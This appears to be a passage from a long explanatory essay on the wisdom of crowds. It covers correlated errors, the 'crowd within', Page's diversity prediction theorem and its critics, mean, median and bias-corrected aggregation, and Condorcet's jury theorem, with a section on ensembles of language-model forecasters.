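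People's errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, as with the faulty price guide. Suppose a local newspaper prints an estimate of each ox's weight before the show, and all 787 competitors rely on it. The newspaper's error has a standard deviation of 19 lb, and each competitor adds a private error with a standard deviation of 57 lb. Each competitor's total error has a standard deviation of 60 lb, and any two competitors' errors have a correlation of 0.1. Averaging removes the private errors but leaves the newspaper's, which is why the typical error in the table stops falling at 19 lb.

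The competitors' guesses would be correlated even without a newspaper, because people guess higher for heavy oxen than for light ones. This correlation doesn't harm the average, because only their errors need to be independent.

A shared source can make a crowd less accurate even while making each member more accurate. Suppose that without the paper, people would judge alone and make independent errors with a standard deviation of 80 lb, and that the paper reduces the standard deviation to 60 lb. The mean of 787 people would have a typical error of 3 lb without the paper and 19 lb with it. The paper would still help a group of eight or fewer, but a larger group would be more accurate without it.

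*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining judgements, describes a similar limit. Some theorems about large groups assume that, in every situation, each person has a less than even chance of guessing too high and a less than even chance of guessing too low. According to the paper, this is unrealistic when common causes affect everyone. When the newspaper badly overestimates an ox's weight, most of its readers will guess too high.

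In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of dependence. They asked 376 people online to judge the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true. Half the claims were true. A single person chosen at random was on the right side of 50 per cent for about 62 per cent of the claims. The average of ten people's ratings was right for about 73 per cent, and the average of a hundred for about 75 per cent.

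How confident a group should be depends on whether its members have independent evidence. Two people might each give a claim a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If they are well calibrated and have entirely separate evidence, we should multiply their odds, which gives 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If both learnt the same fact from the same newspaper, the probability should stay at 80 per cent.

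When Stinson and colleagues combined the ratings as though each person had separate evidence, the results were far too confident. Averaging the log odds, which treats everyone as having the same evidence, produced results that were not confident enough. The participants' own overconfidence could explain part of the first result, but a method that learnt each person's habits and still assumed independence was also overconfident. The natural explanation is that people's evidence partly overlapped. The researchers suggest correcting for this by estimating the effective number of independent ratings.

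The small gain from ten ratings to a hundred is also consistent with correlated errors, though it doesn't measure them alone. Methods that accounted for each person's accuracy and calibration reached about 83 per cent with the same kind of ratings, so simple averaging left some information unused.

### One person asked twice

In the opposite case, all the guesses come from one person. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each, either immediately or three weeks later. They called the resulting effect the "crowd within". *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) gives the average squared errors from the original experiment.

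| | First guess | Second guess | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second guess immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Second guess after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, so people had not simply looked up the answers or thought harder. Yet averaging the two guesses improved on the first by about 8 per cent when people made the second immediately, and by about 18 per cent when they made it three weeks later. From these figures, we can estimate that the correlation between the two errors, counting any bias as part of the error, was about 0.7 for immediate second guesses and 0.55 for delayed ones.

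Steegen and colleagues registered their methods and analysis, then repeated the experiment with Belgian students. The mean of two guesses again beat a single guess, whether the second guess was made immediately or three weeks later. However, as van Dolder and van den Assem point out, the replication did not find that waiting increased the benefit.

The casino competitions allow a much larger test, because about 60,000 players a year entered more than once. Two guesses a player submitted at the same time had a correlation of over 0.8 and bracketed the truth about 15 per cent of the time. For guesses several weeks apart, the correlation fell to about 0.5 and the bracketing rate rose above 25 per cent. Players chose when to guess again and could talk to each other in between, so the delay itself may not explain all of this difference.

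In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says that bracketing is possible only if people have different perspectives, information and training. The 15 per cent is also a reason to qualify that claim. Different perspectives should make bracketing more common, but one person's random fluctuations can produce it too.

Van Dolder and van den Assem explain the limits of the inner crowd by dividing each error into three parts. One is the bias of the whole population, another is the individual's own persistent bias, and the last is noise that changes from guess to guess. Let the variance of the personal biases be τ² and the variance of the noise σ². If T people guess once each, the expected squared error of their mean is

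(population bias)² + (τ² + σ²)/T.

If one person guesses t times, it is

(population bias)² + τ² + σ²/t.

Asking more people reduces the error from both τ² and σ². Asking one person repeatedly reduces only the error from σ², because all of that person's guesses share the same personal bias. Letting t go to infinity and equating the two expressions gives T = 1 + σ²/τ². In the casino data τ² was about twice σ², so unlimited guesses from one person were worth about one and a half people. Even with delays long enough for the temporary part of the correlation to fade, they were worth slightly less than two.

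These figures agree with the formula for effective crowd size. If τ² is twice σ², two guesses from the same person have a correlation of two-thirds, and the ceiling 1/r is 1.5. A correlation of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 2.

### A weaker but different judge

Zero correlation is not the best case. If C is negative, the covariance term reduces the expected squared error below V/n.

Davis-Stober and colleagues prove a version of this result for their own definition of a wise crowd, which compares a weighted average of the members' judgements with that of one member drawn at random. Their error formula uses the same quantities as the one above, but also allows for unequal weights and a true value that varies from question to question.

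Some set of weights always makes a crowd wise. Suppose the crowd is compared with one member drawn at random, and each member's weight equals their chance of being drawn. The squared error of the weighted mean then can't exceed the average squared error of the drawn member. This guarantees little when the comparison is with a known expert, because an expert who is certain to be drawn gets all the weight, which makes the weighted mean the expert's own estimate.

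Their more useful finding is that a crowd gains most from negatively correlated judgements. For a single fixed quantity such as an ox's weight, the correlation between judgements equals the correlation between errors. Suppose an unbiased judge whose guesses have a standard deviation of 60 lb wants a partner to average guesses with.

| Partner | Partner's standard deviation | Correlation with the first judge | Typical error of the pair's mean |
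|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, similar training | 60 lb | 0.8 | 57 lb |
| Equally good, independent | 60 lb | 0 | 42 lb |
| Weaker, independent | 80 lb | 0 | 50 lb |
| Weaker, tends to err the other way | 80 lb | −0.5 | 36 lb |

The best partner in the table is one of the two weakest judges. But if an independent partner's standard deviation were above 104 lb, the pair's average would be less accurate than the first judge's estimate alone.

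Large crowds cannot benefit much from negative correlation between their members' errors. If one person errs in the opposite direction from two others, those two err in the same direction. Since a squared error can't be negative, the average correlation among n equally variable judges can't fall below −1/(n − 1). This limit is −1 for two judges, −0.1 for 11 and about −0.001 for 787. People choosing a small committee can look for members whose mistakes offset each other, but in a large crowd the average correlation can at best be close to zero.

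### Measuring correlated errors in language models

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so a crowd of them resembles a group of people who read the same newspaper. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on two sets of 100 questions about future events. On the yes-or-no set, a vote of all 25 was right 80 times. Three models chosen to represent different styles of reasoning were right 81 times, and they also did slightly better on the other set. The important result is that the other 22 models added so little. The method of choosing the three may not deserve much credit, because random trios did as well in about one draw in eight.

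Choosing the models that differed most from each other did not help. A group of 12 chosen this way scored 78 on the yes-or-no set and did worse than the full group of 25 on both sets. The researchers had measured how different the models' written reasoning was, which is closer to cognitive diversity than to uncorrelated errors, because models that reason in different words can still make the same mistakes.

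Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured the errors of 15 language models directly. He asked the models for the probability of events on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. He tested ways of combining their answers on 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

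Two forecasts of this kind can never bracket the truth, because the outcome is always at one end of the scale. Averaging them can reduce the squared error but not the absolute error.

The simple mean of the 15 models scored 0.313, worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Douven also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each model a weight, to 160 earlier questions. On the 94 new ones this weighted combination scored 0.241, better than any single model. Answering 50 per cent every time would have achieved most of that improvement over the simple mean. But the weighted combination did contain some real information, because it ranked true statements above false ones about 63 per cent of the time, whereas the simple mean did so about half the time, no better than chance.

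To see what the weights reflected, Douven calculated how closely each model's squared errors were correlated with those of the other 14, which measures whether the models did badly on the same questions. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how uncorrelated its errors were, but only −0.08 with its accuracy. Douven concludes that the method had learnt to rely on models that erred differently from the rest, rather than on the most accurate ones. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because with only 15 models a correlation as strong as 0.48 would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred. Douven does not report the average correlation between the models, so we cannot calculate how many independent forecasters they were equivalent to.

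Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the combined forecast went down when one of those models gave a higher probability. Davis-Stober and colleagues allow only weights of zero or more, which puts this combination outside their definition of a crowd's judgement. Unlike a simple mean, the combination uses a model's mistakes as information.

Douven cites a similar result for people from *Condorcet and Beyond*, a study he wrote with three colleagues. Groups whose members gave less correlated probability judgements were more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for the members' average individual accuracy. Without that control, the less correlated groups might have done better simply because they contained better judges.

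## The diversity prediction theorem: what it proves and what it does not

Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem is about one crowd answering one question. The diversity in it is the spread of estimates, meaning their variance, rather than uncorrelated errors. The theorem is

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of estimates

where the crowd's estimate is always the mean. For the five people who guessed a bullock's weight, this is 900 = 3,530 − 2,630.

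### The proof

Let s be one member's guess, c the mean of all the guesses and θ the true value. Each member's error is the distance from the guess to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Averaging this over all the members turns the left side into the average individual squared error and the first term on the right into the spread. The middle term disappears because the members' distances above and below their mean cancel out. The last term is the crowd's squared error, which is the same for every member. Subtracting the spread from both sides gives the theorem.

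Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Two people's guesses can be plotted as a single point, with the first guess measured across and the second up. The truth and the mean both lie on the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. The mean is the point on the diagonal nearest to the guesses, so the line from the guesses to the mean meets the diagonal at a right angle. The guesses, the mean and the truth therefore form a right-angled triangle. Half the square of its longest side is the average individual squared error. Half the squares of the other two sides, from guesses to mean and from mean to truth, are respectively the spread and the crowd's squared error.

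The proof doesn't require the members to be independent, skilled or even trying to answer the question. Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *The Error of Crowds* that the theorem would still hold if we weighed a group of experts and treated their weights in pounds as estimates of the price of oil in dollars. The theorem therefore can't explain why some crowds are accurate, and no experiment could refute it.

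### The ox again

With Wallis's corrected figures for Galton's ox, the theorem becomes

0 = 3,831 − 3,831.

In his lecture slides *Leveraging Diversity*, Page applies the theorem to Galton's ox: 0.6 (the crowd's squared error) = 2,956.0 (the average squared error) − 2,955.4 (the variance of the guesses). The subtraction is right, but that variance implies a standard deviation of 54 lb, well below the 61.9 lb that Pearson calculated.

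The spread at Plymouth would have been 3,831 whatever the ox weighed. If the dressed carcass had come to 1297 lb, the same cards would have given

10,000 = 13,831 − 3,831

and the crowd would have been 100 lb out with exactly as much diversity. The two numbers on the right of Galton's equation are equal because the mean was exact. They don't tell us why it was exact.

The theorem guarantees that the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses, because a variance can't be negative. The mean's error is smaller whenever any two guesses differ, and the difference equals the variance of the guesses. Galton could therefore have calculated from the cards, before the ox was butchered, that the mean's squared error would be 3,831 lower than that of a randomly drawn card, on average over the draws. He still would not have known whether either guess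 was accurate.

The theorem also implies that a crowd beats its best member when the spread is larger than the gap between the average member's squared error and the best member's. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives an example from American football, in which seven experts predicted when each of the first dozen players would be chosen in the National Football League's 2005 draft. Summed over the twelve players, the experts' squared errors averaged 137.3 and the best expert's came to 75, a gap of 62.3. The spread was 102.9, so the crowd, with a score of 34.4, beat every expert. For the bullock, the gap was 3,505 and the spread only 2,630, so the crowd lost to Ben.

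Page accepts that a crowd won't always beat its best member, but he sometimes uses the theorem as if it explained why one did. His slides apply it to the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to improve the company's film recommendations by 10 per cent. One leading team's best single model achieved a 6.8 per cent improvement, and a combination of its 107 models achieved 8.4 per cent. The theorem would have guaranteed that a simple average of the models beat the average model. Beating the best model depended on how large the models' disagreements were compared with the differences in their accuracy, which could only be learned from the data.

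### When more spread means a worse crowd

Page concludes from the football example that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability", and he calls this a mathematical fact. The two terms do have equal weight in the formula, but it doesn't follow that we can improve a crowd by adding spread. Here are two pairs of guesses at a quantity whose true value is 100.

| Guesses | Mean | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
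|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 and 102 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 and 140 | 120 | 800 | 400 | 400 |

The first pair's mean is exactly right. The second pair's mean is off by 20, even though its spread is a hundred times as large and one of its guesses is exactly right. Moving the guesses apart added 396 to the spread but 796 to the average individual error.

Reia and Fontanari object, as does Romaniega, that both terms on the right of the formula come from the same guesses, so we can't generally change the spread without also changing the average individual error. In Romaniega's example, the spread rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold.

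Romaniega adds that ability and diversity play different roles in the formula. The crowd's error can never exceed the average individual error, so a crowd whose members are all accurate enough must be accurate too. No amount of spread guarantees this. The spread can't exceed the average individual error either, so a very large spread means that the average individual error is also very large. But Romaniega goes too far in stating that an increase in spread never lowers the average individual error. If the true value is 100 and two people who both guessed 110 change their guesses to 95 and 105, the spread rises from 0 to 25 and the average individual error falls from 100 to 25.

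Whether extra spread is good or bad depends on its source. The table below compares three groups of ten unbiased judges, using the formula for the expected error of a mean, averaged over many contests.

| Ten unbiased judges | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 60 lb, error correlation 0.1 | 3,600 | 2,916 | 684 |
| Standard deviation 60 lb, independent errors | 3,600 | 3,240 | 360 |
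| Standard deviation 120 lb, independent errors | 14,400 | 12,960 | 1,440 |

The spread rises from the first group to the second because the judges no longer make the same mistakes, and the crowd's error nearly halves. The spread rises again from the second group to the third because every judge is worse, and the crowd's error quadruples. Someone who saw only the guesses would see more disagreement in both cases.

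Page has made the mistake himself, at least in speech. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page uses the theorem to explain the "madness of crowds". Page argues that a large collective error needs a large average error and small diversity, so it comes from "like-minded individuals who are all incorrect". Crowds can go badly wrong that way. But the formula only requires the average error to be much larger than the diversity, so a crowd can make a large collective error even when its guesses differ widely, as 100 and 140 did.

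Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, as Romaniega acknowledges. He considers how to choose three students to make a joint prediction, and says that picking the three with the largest diversity "makes even less sense" than picking the three most accurate, because very diverse groups must have high average errors. He recommends searching for the group whose diversity is closest to its average error. This is correct, but the difference between those two numbers is the crowd's error, so he is in effect recommending the group with the most accurate joint prediction. That group can be identified only on past questions, where the answers are known.

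### Squared error and other losses

Yudkowsky objects mainly to the squaring. A loss function sets the penalty for an error of a given size. Squared error is a convex loss, meaning its graph curves upwards, so each additional pound of error adds more to the loss than the last. For any convex loss, the loss of the average guess is at most the average of the losses, by Jensen's inequality. This is why averaging never does worse than the average member in the theorem. With a loss whose graph bends the other way, averaging can do worse than the average member.

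Yudkowsky imagines a professor whose students have each estimated the value of a difficult expression. The professor tells them that they have all erred in the same direction, without saying which, and that each will lose marks equal to the square root of their error. For example, two students might have guessed 101 and 149 when the true value was 100.

| Loss | Guess of 101 | Guess of 149 | Average of the two losses | Loss of the mean guess, 125 |
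|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 2,401 | 1,201 | 625 |
| Distance from the truth | 1 | 49 | 25 | 25 |
| Square root of the distance | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The guesses are the same in every row. Averaging them nearly halves the squared error, leaves the distance unchanged, and increases the square-root loss. If the two guesses had fallen on either side of the truth, averaging might have helped under all three rules.

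Prizes for the closest guess often treat all losing guesses alike, however large their errors. At Plymouth, a competitor who was 150 lb out was no worse off than one who was 50 lb out, since neither won anything. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, used a similar rule. They asked 105 science and engineering students at the University of São Paulo to guess the number of sweets in a jar, and counted an estimate as highly accurate if it was within 5 per cent of the true number, 636. The mean of all the guesses was 531. When the researchers drew groups at random from the 105 guesses, groups of five had the best chance of a highly accurate mean, about 14 per cent. Groups of 20 or more had a lower chance than a single guess, because their means were nearly always close to 531, which was too low to count. The means of small groups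 varied more, so they had a better chance of falling within 5 per cent of 636.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, where the argument was partly about whether people should give up their own opinions for the average one. Hanson thought the sensible version of this advice was to average people's probabilities and then choose the answer with the lowest expected loss. If the two students' guesses are treated as equally likely to be right, the best answer under the square-root rule is 101 or 149, with an expected loss of about 3.5, compared with 4.9 for answering 125. Yudkowsky called this a fair defence of following the average opinion, but not of basing that advice on the theorem, which applies only when squared error is what matters.

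The theorem seems to have a fairly wide use, since many practical errors do more harm as they grow, and for any convex loss the mean still does at least as well as the average member. But the exact subtraction of the spread is special to squared error.

Yudkowsky also questions the comparison with a randomly chosen member. The theorem compares the group with its average member, so it does not show that someone with good reason to think they are better than average should defer to the group. One commenter recalled scoring 85 out of 100 in a chemistry exam where the class average was about 42, and would have been foolish to swap their answers for the class's. But people are often wrong about being above average.

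### Using the theorem to choose a crowd

Page's claim is strongest when the average individual error is held fixed, because any increase in the spread of the guesses must then reduce the crowd's error by the same amount.

| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 102 and 114 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 90 and 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

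The theorem is useful to anyone assembling a panel from forecasters whose records they have. If the members of two panels have been equally accurate on average, the panel whose members disagreed more has had the more accurate mean forecast. The theorem is less useful on a new question, because nobody yet knows how large the individual errors are. Wide disagreement may mean that the forecasters have different information, or just that the question is hard.

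The theorem also supports averaging as a default. Nobre and Fontanari, who are otherwise sceptical of crowds, accept that when we don't know who the experts are, it is better to combine everyone's forecasts than to pick one at random. Reia and Fontanari call the theorem "largely irrelevant for practical issues", citing the GDP forecast in which most of the 39 economists beat the mean. But four of the economists were wildly wrong, and anyone who picked one at random had about a one in ten chance of getting one of those four. Averaging protects against that risk, though whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wild error would do.

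### Spread and accuracy in real crowds

Nobre and Fontanari also asked 139 students to guess the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. Reia and Fontanari later reanalysed the results together with guesses at the weight of a bag of beans. We can calculate the theorem's three terms from their figures.

| | True value | Mean guess | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error | Share of individual error removed by averaging |
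|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 12.58 | 12.42 | 0.16 | 99% |
| Bag of beans | 1.75 kg | 1.91 kg | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Sweets in a jar | 636 | 531 | 59,761 | 48,736 | 11,025 | 82% |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 560 | 90,508 | 40,332 | 50,176 | 45% |

The mean was more accurate than most of the students' guesses every time, beating from 62 per cent of them for the book to 85 per cent for the strip. The book is a counterexample to Page's account of the madness of crowds, because the students were badly wrong without being like-minded. Their mean was 224 pages too low, but their guesses had a standard deviation of about 200 pages. The students disagreed least about the strip, relative to its length, and their collective estimate was also best there.

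Because four crowds are too few to show a pattern, Nobre and Fontanari drew 10,000 random groups of a given size from the guesses in each experiment and checked whether groups with more spread had more accurate means. For the sweets, the correlation between spread and crowd error was close to zero at every group size. For the strip, it went from 0.28 in groups of ten to −0.11 in groups of 60. The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of guesses, so these results can't contradict it, as they claim in their abstract. The results do count against the belief that a crowd with more spread will usually be more accurate, but the evidence is limited because all the groups in an experiment reuse the same people's guesses about the same object.

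The Survey of Professional Forecasters allows a better test. Reia and Fontanari took about 200 forecasts of American GDP at each of three ranges and compared the spread of the economists' estimates, as a share of their mean, with the crowd's percentage error.

| Forecast range | Rank correlation of spread with crowd error | The same for simulated unbiased forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.31 | 0.39 |
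| Two quarters ahead | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The crowd tended to do worse when the economists disagreed more. The relationship is weak, and at the longest range only just distinguishable from chance. It doesn't show that disagreement made the forecasts worse, since a turbulent quarter would both divide the economists and make their average less accurate. The last column replaces the economists with imaginary forecasters who guess independently around the true figure, with the same spread. Even in these ideal crowds, more spread went with more error, for the same reason as in the third group of ten judges. In this survey, at least, wide disagreement among forecasters was a reason to trust their average less.

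Reia and Fontanari then pooled 8,650 forecasts of ten economic indicators. The crowd beat every economist in 1.7 per cent of them and most economists in 66.8 per cent. For the imaginary forecasters, the figures were 16.3 and 99.8 per cent. The theorem holds for both kinds of crowd, so it can't explain the difference. Reia and Fontanari attribute the difference to bias, and report that 85 per cent of the real crowds' errors were too large to be likely from unbiased forecasters. But their test also assumes that the forecasters are independent. Economists who were all surprised by the same recession would fail it even if they had no lasting tendency to guess high or low.

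In the later and larger study of the same survey, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari compared the economists with a standard statistical model that extrapolates from the previous 12 quarters. The model's average error was 31 per cent, well above both the crowd's and a randomly chosen economist's. It beat the typical economist in 35 per cent of the contests but the crowd in only 28 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because in each contest the researchers used whichever of the crowd's mean and median turned out closer.

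## Rules for combining answers: averages, medians and votes

Anyone who wants a crowd's answer has to choose between the mean and the median before knowing which is closer to the truth. The choice matters most when the guesses are lopsided. If five people guess that a jar holds 50, 100, 200, 400 and 3,200 beans, the mean is 790 and the median is 200.

| Aggregation rule | Collective estimate | If the highest guess were 6,400 |
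|---|---|---|
| Mean | 790 | 1,430 |
| Median | 200 | 200 |
| Geometric mean | 264 | 303 |

We find the geometric mean by multiplying the five guesses together and taking the fifth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. The geometric mean treats a guess of twice the true number and a guess of half the true number as equal and opposite errors. Doubling the highest guess nearly doubles the mean, raises the geometric mean by 15 per cent and has no effect on the median.

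### Why guesses are skewed, and which rule suits them

Guesses at large quantities often look like these five. Nobody can guess fewer than zero beans, but there is no upper limit. People's errors also tend to be proportional to the quantity. If a jar holds 800 beans and two people are each wrong by a factor of four in opposite directions, one guesses 200, which is 600 too low, and the other guesses 3,200, which is 2,400 too high.

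In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) connect this pattern with the Weber–Fechner law, under which the perceived size of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its real size. The law implies that guesses will often follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and becomes a bell curve when the guesses are replaced by their logarithms.

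The right rule depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as the size of the errors, so we cannot choose a rule from the spread of the estimates alone.

| Pattern of error | Rule it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally common, and wild guesses are rare | Mean | It makes full use of every guess. On a normal curve, the median needs about 57 per cent more guesses to be as accurate. |
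| People are as likely to guess double the true number as half of it | Geometric mean | These errors cancel on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary mean comes out too high. |
| Most guesses are good but a few are wild | Median | A wild guess counts only as one more guess above or below the middle. |
| Most people guess too low and a few guess far too high | Often the mean | The few large overestimates roughly offset the many underestimates. |

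The five guesses about the beans fit more than one of these patterns. If the jar held 200 beans, the median would be exactly right and the mean would be nearly four times the true number. If it held 800, the mean would be off by 10 and the median would be a quarter of the true number. To choose well between them, we need to know how people usually err at this kind of task, which we can learn only from earlier questions with known answers. Galton's argument for the median, that a majority would reject any other figure, does not help here because it is not about accuracy.

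### Correcting a known bias

If a crowd errs in a predictable way, we can do better than the standard rules. Kao and colleagues tested this by asking 812 people in Princeton and Santa Fe to guess the number of small objects in a jar. Each person saw one of five jars, which held 54, 139, 659, 5,897 and 27,852 objects. The researchers promised a cash prize for the closest guess at each jar.

The guesses at every jar were roughly lognormal, and their distribution changed steadily with the number of objects. If J is the true number, μ the average of the logarithms of the guesses and σ the standard deviation of those logarithms, the best-fitting lines were

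μ = 0.87 ln J + 0.68

σ = 0.16 ln J − 0.30.

A lognormal distribution has median e^μ and mean e^(μ + σ²/2), so we can calculate the median and mean to expect from a large crowd for any jar in this range.

| Objects in the jar | Expected median | Expected mean |
|---|---|---|
| 659 | about 560 (15% too low) | about 735 (12% too high) |
| 5,897 | about 3,770 (36% too low) | about 6,810 (16% too high) |
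| 27,852 | about 14,500 (48% too low) | about 35,500 (28% too high) |

Most people underestimate large numbers, a tendency that *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) also describes as one of the main biases in human judgement. The median is therefore too low, but the mean is too high because a minority make enormous overestimates. Over the full range of jars, neither was consistently more accurate.

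The correction runs the calculation backwards. If the median guess is M, the corrected estimate is the number of objects that would normally produce a median of M:

corrected median = exp((ln M − 0.68)/0.87)

A median guess of 5,000, for example, becomes an estimate of about 8,200. Kao and colleagues corrected the mean in a similar way. They also designed a maximum-likelihood rule, which uses all the guesses to find the number of objects most likely to have produced them.

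The researchers compared these three new rules with five standard ones: the mean, the median, the geometric mean, the average of the mean and median, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest tenth of the guesses. On simulated crowds, each new rule was closer to the truth than each standard rule between 58 and 78 per cent of the time. This was a favourable test, because the researchers generated the simulated guesses from the same fitted lines they used for the correction. When they drew samples from the real guesses instead, the advantage was smaller. The corrected median and the maximum-likelihood rule still beat all five standard rules, but the corrected mean beat only three.

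The method needs some guesses at jars with known contents before it can correct anything. In the simulations, the maximum-likelihood rule needed about 80 such guesses to beat all the standard rules, and the corrected median needed 175. With real guesses, all three rules needed about 200.

The errors of small crowds are harder to correct. For groups of four people guessing the number of objects in a jar of about 22,000, the best rule depended on how much error was acceptable. The geometric mean was the least likely of the eight rules to come within 40 per cent of the true number, but the most likely to come within 75 per cent.

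A correction learnt from one crowd may also be wrong for another. The São Paulo students who guessed the number of sweets in a jar had a mean guess of 531, but the jar held 636. The fitted lines from Princeton and Santa Fe would lower that mean to about 470, although it was already too low. A fixed correction would not have suited the Dutch casino's crowd either, because its error changed direction from one year to another. The method suits organisations that ask similar people similar questions many times.

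### Condorcet's jury theorem

Averages are of no use when people must choose between two answers and give only a vote. The usual rule is then to take the majority's answer, and the kind of diversity that matters is uncorrelated errors. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first theorem about the accuracy of such votes in 1785. In its modern form it has three premises:

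- One of the two options is correct, whatever the voters decide.
- Each voter has the same probability of choosing it, and this probability is above one half.
- The voters are independent, so whether one is right tells us nothing about whether another is.

If these premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters increases (considering only odd numbers, to avoid ties).

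Suppose three independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a probability of 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.144, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. The same method gives the results for larger groups.

| Number of voters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
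|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 51% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | almost 0 | 74% | almost 100% |

If voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, close to 60 per cent of a large group will be right on any given question. A majority requires only a little over 50 per cent, so the majority is almost always right. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, close to 60 per cent will be wrong, and the majority is almost always wrong.

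The column for 51 per cent shows why the theorem appeals to supporters of democracy. When each voter is barely more reliable than a coin toss, a small committee decides poorly, but on these premises the majority of 10,001 voters would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

### Unequal voters

Real voters are not equally competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better, because a new member may be much worse than the existing ones. If an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time is joined by two independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 74 per cent of the time. The expert must be joined by 12 such people before the majority is more accurate than the expert alone.

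Part of the theorem holds even when voters are not equally competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that a very large group of independent voters is still almost certain to be right if its members are competent enough on average, even if many are worse than a coin toss. But adding voters is no longer guaranteed to make the group more accurate. That guarantee returns if the organiser draws each larger group afresh from the same population, instead of starting with the most competent people and adding less competent ones.

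The expert in this example would also be harder to identify in practice. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Citizens who lost their vote could therefore reasonably object to being ruled by the rest.

### Evidence that misleads everyone

Voters can share errors even in a secret ballot, just as competitors do when they rely on the same newspaper. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and heat or noise in a courtroom can affect all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that common causes like these usually make people right or wrong together.

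Jurors' votes may be independent if we consider only trials with the same evidence. Once the testimony is fixed, we may learn nothing more about one juror's vote from another's. Condorcet's argument would then require each juror to be right more than half the time whatever the testimony, but when honest-looking witnesses lie, most jurors will probably be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a fundamental tension. Jurors may be competent across all trials and independent within trials that share the same evidence, but they are rarely both over the same set of trials.

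Suppose the evidence points the right way in nine trials out of ten, and each juror then has a 70 per cent chance of being right. In the tenth trial the evidence is misleading, and the chance falls to 30 per cent. Overall, each juror is right 66 per cent of the time.

| Number of jurors | Fully independent, each right 66% of the time | Same average, but the evidence misleads everyone in one trial in ten |
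|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 11 | 87% | 84% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

Sharing evidence only slightly reduces the accuracy of a jury of eleven. With 101 jurors, accuracy reaches a ceiling of 90 per cent, because the majority almost always follows the evidence, and the evidence is right nine times in ten.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem for this situation replaces Condorcet's premise about competence with a weaker one: a voter's chance of being right, given the evidence, must exceed one half by any particular amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. In the example, 70 per cent is more common than 30 per cent, so the premise holds. Larger groups are then still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but as group size increases, reliability approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it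 points neither way.

This seems a much better description of real votes than Condorcet's original. It still supports consulting more people, but no longer implies that a huge electorate is almost infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that conclusion is so implausible that theorems which imply it could count as arguments against their own premises. A possible exception is a group whose members can each produce new evidence, such as chemists who run separate experiments on the same liquid, although even they would share an error if their instruments had the same fault.

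### Whether there is a correct answer

The jury theorems apply only if one option is correct independently of the vote. This condition is clearly met when a jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime, even if the available evidence does not settle the question. It is less clearly met when a parliament votes on health spending, because the right answer depends partly on what the members ought to value.

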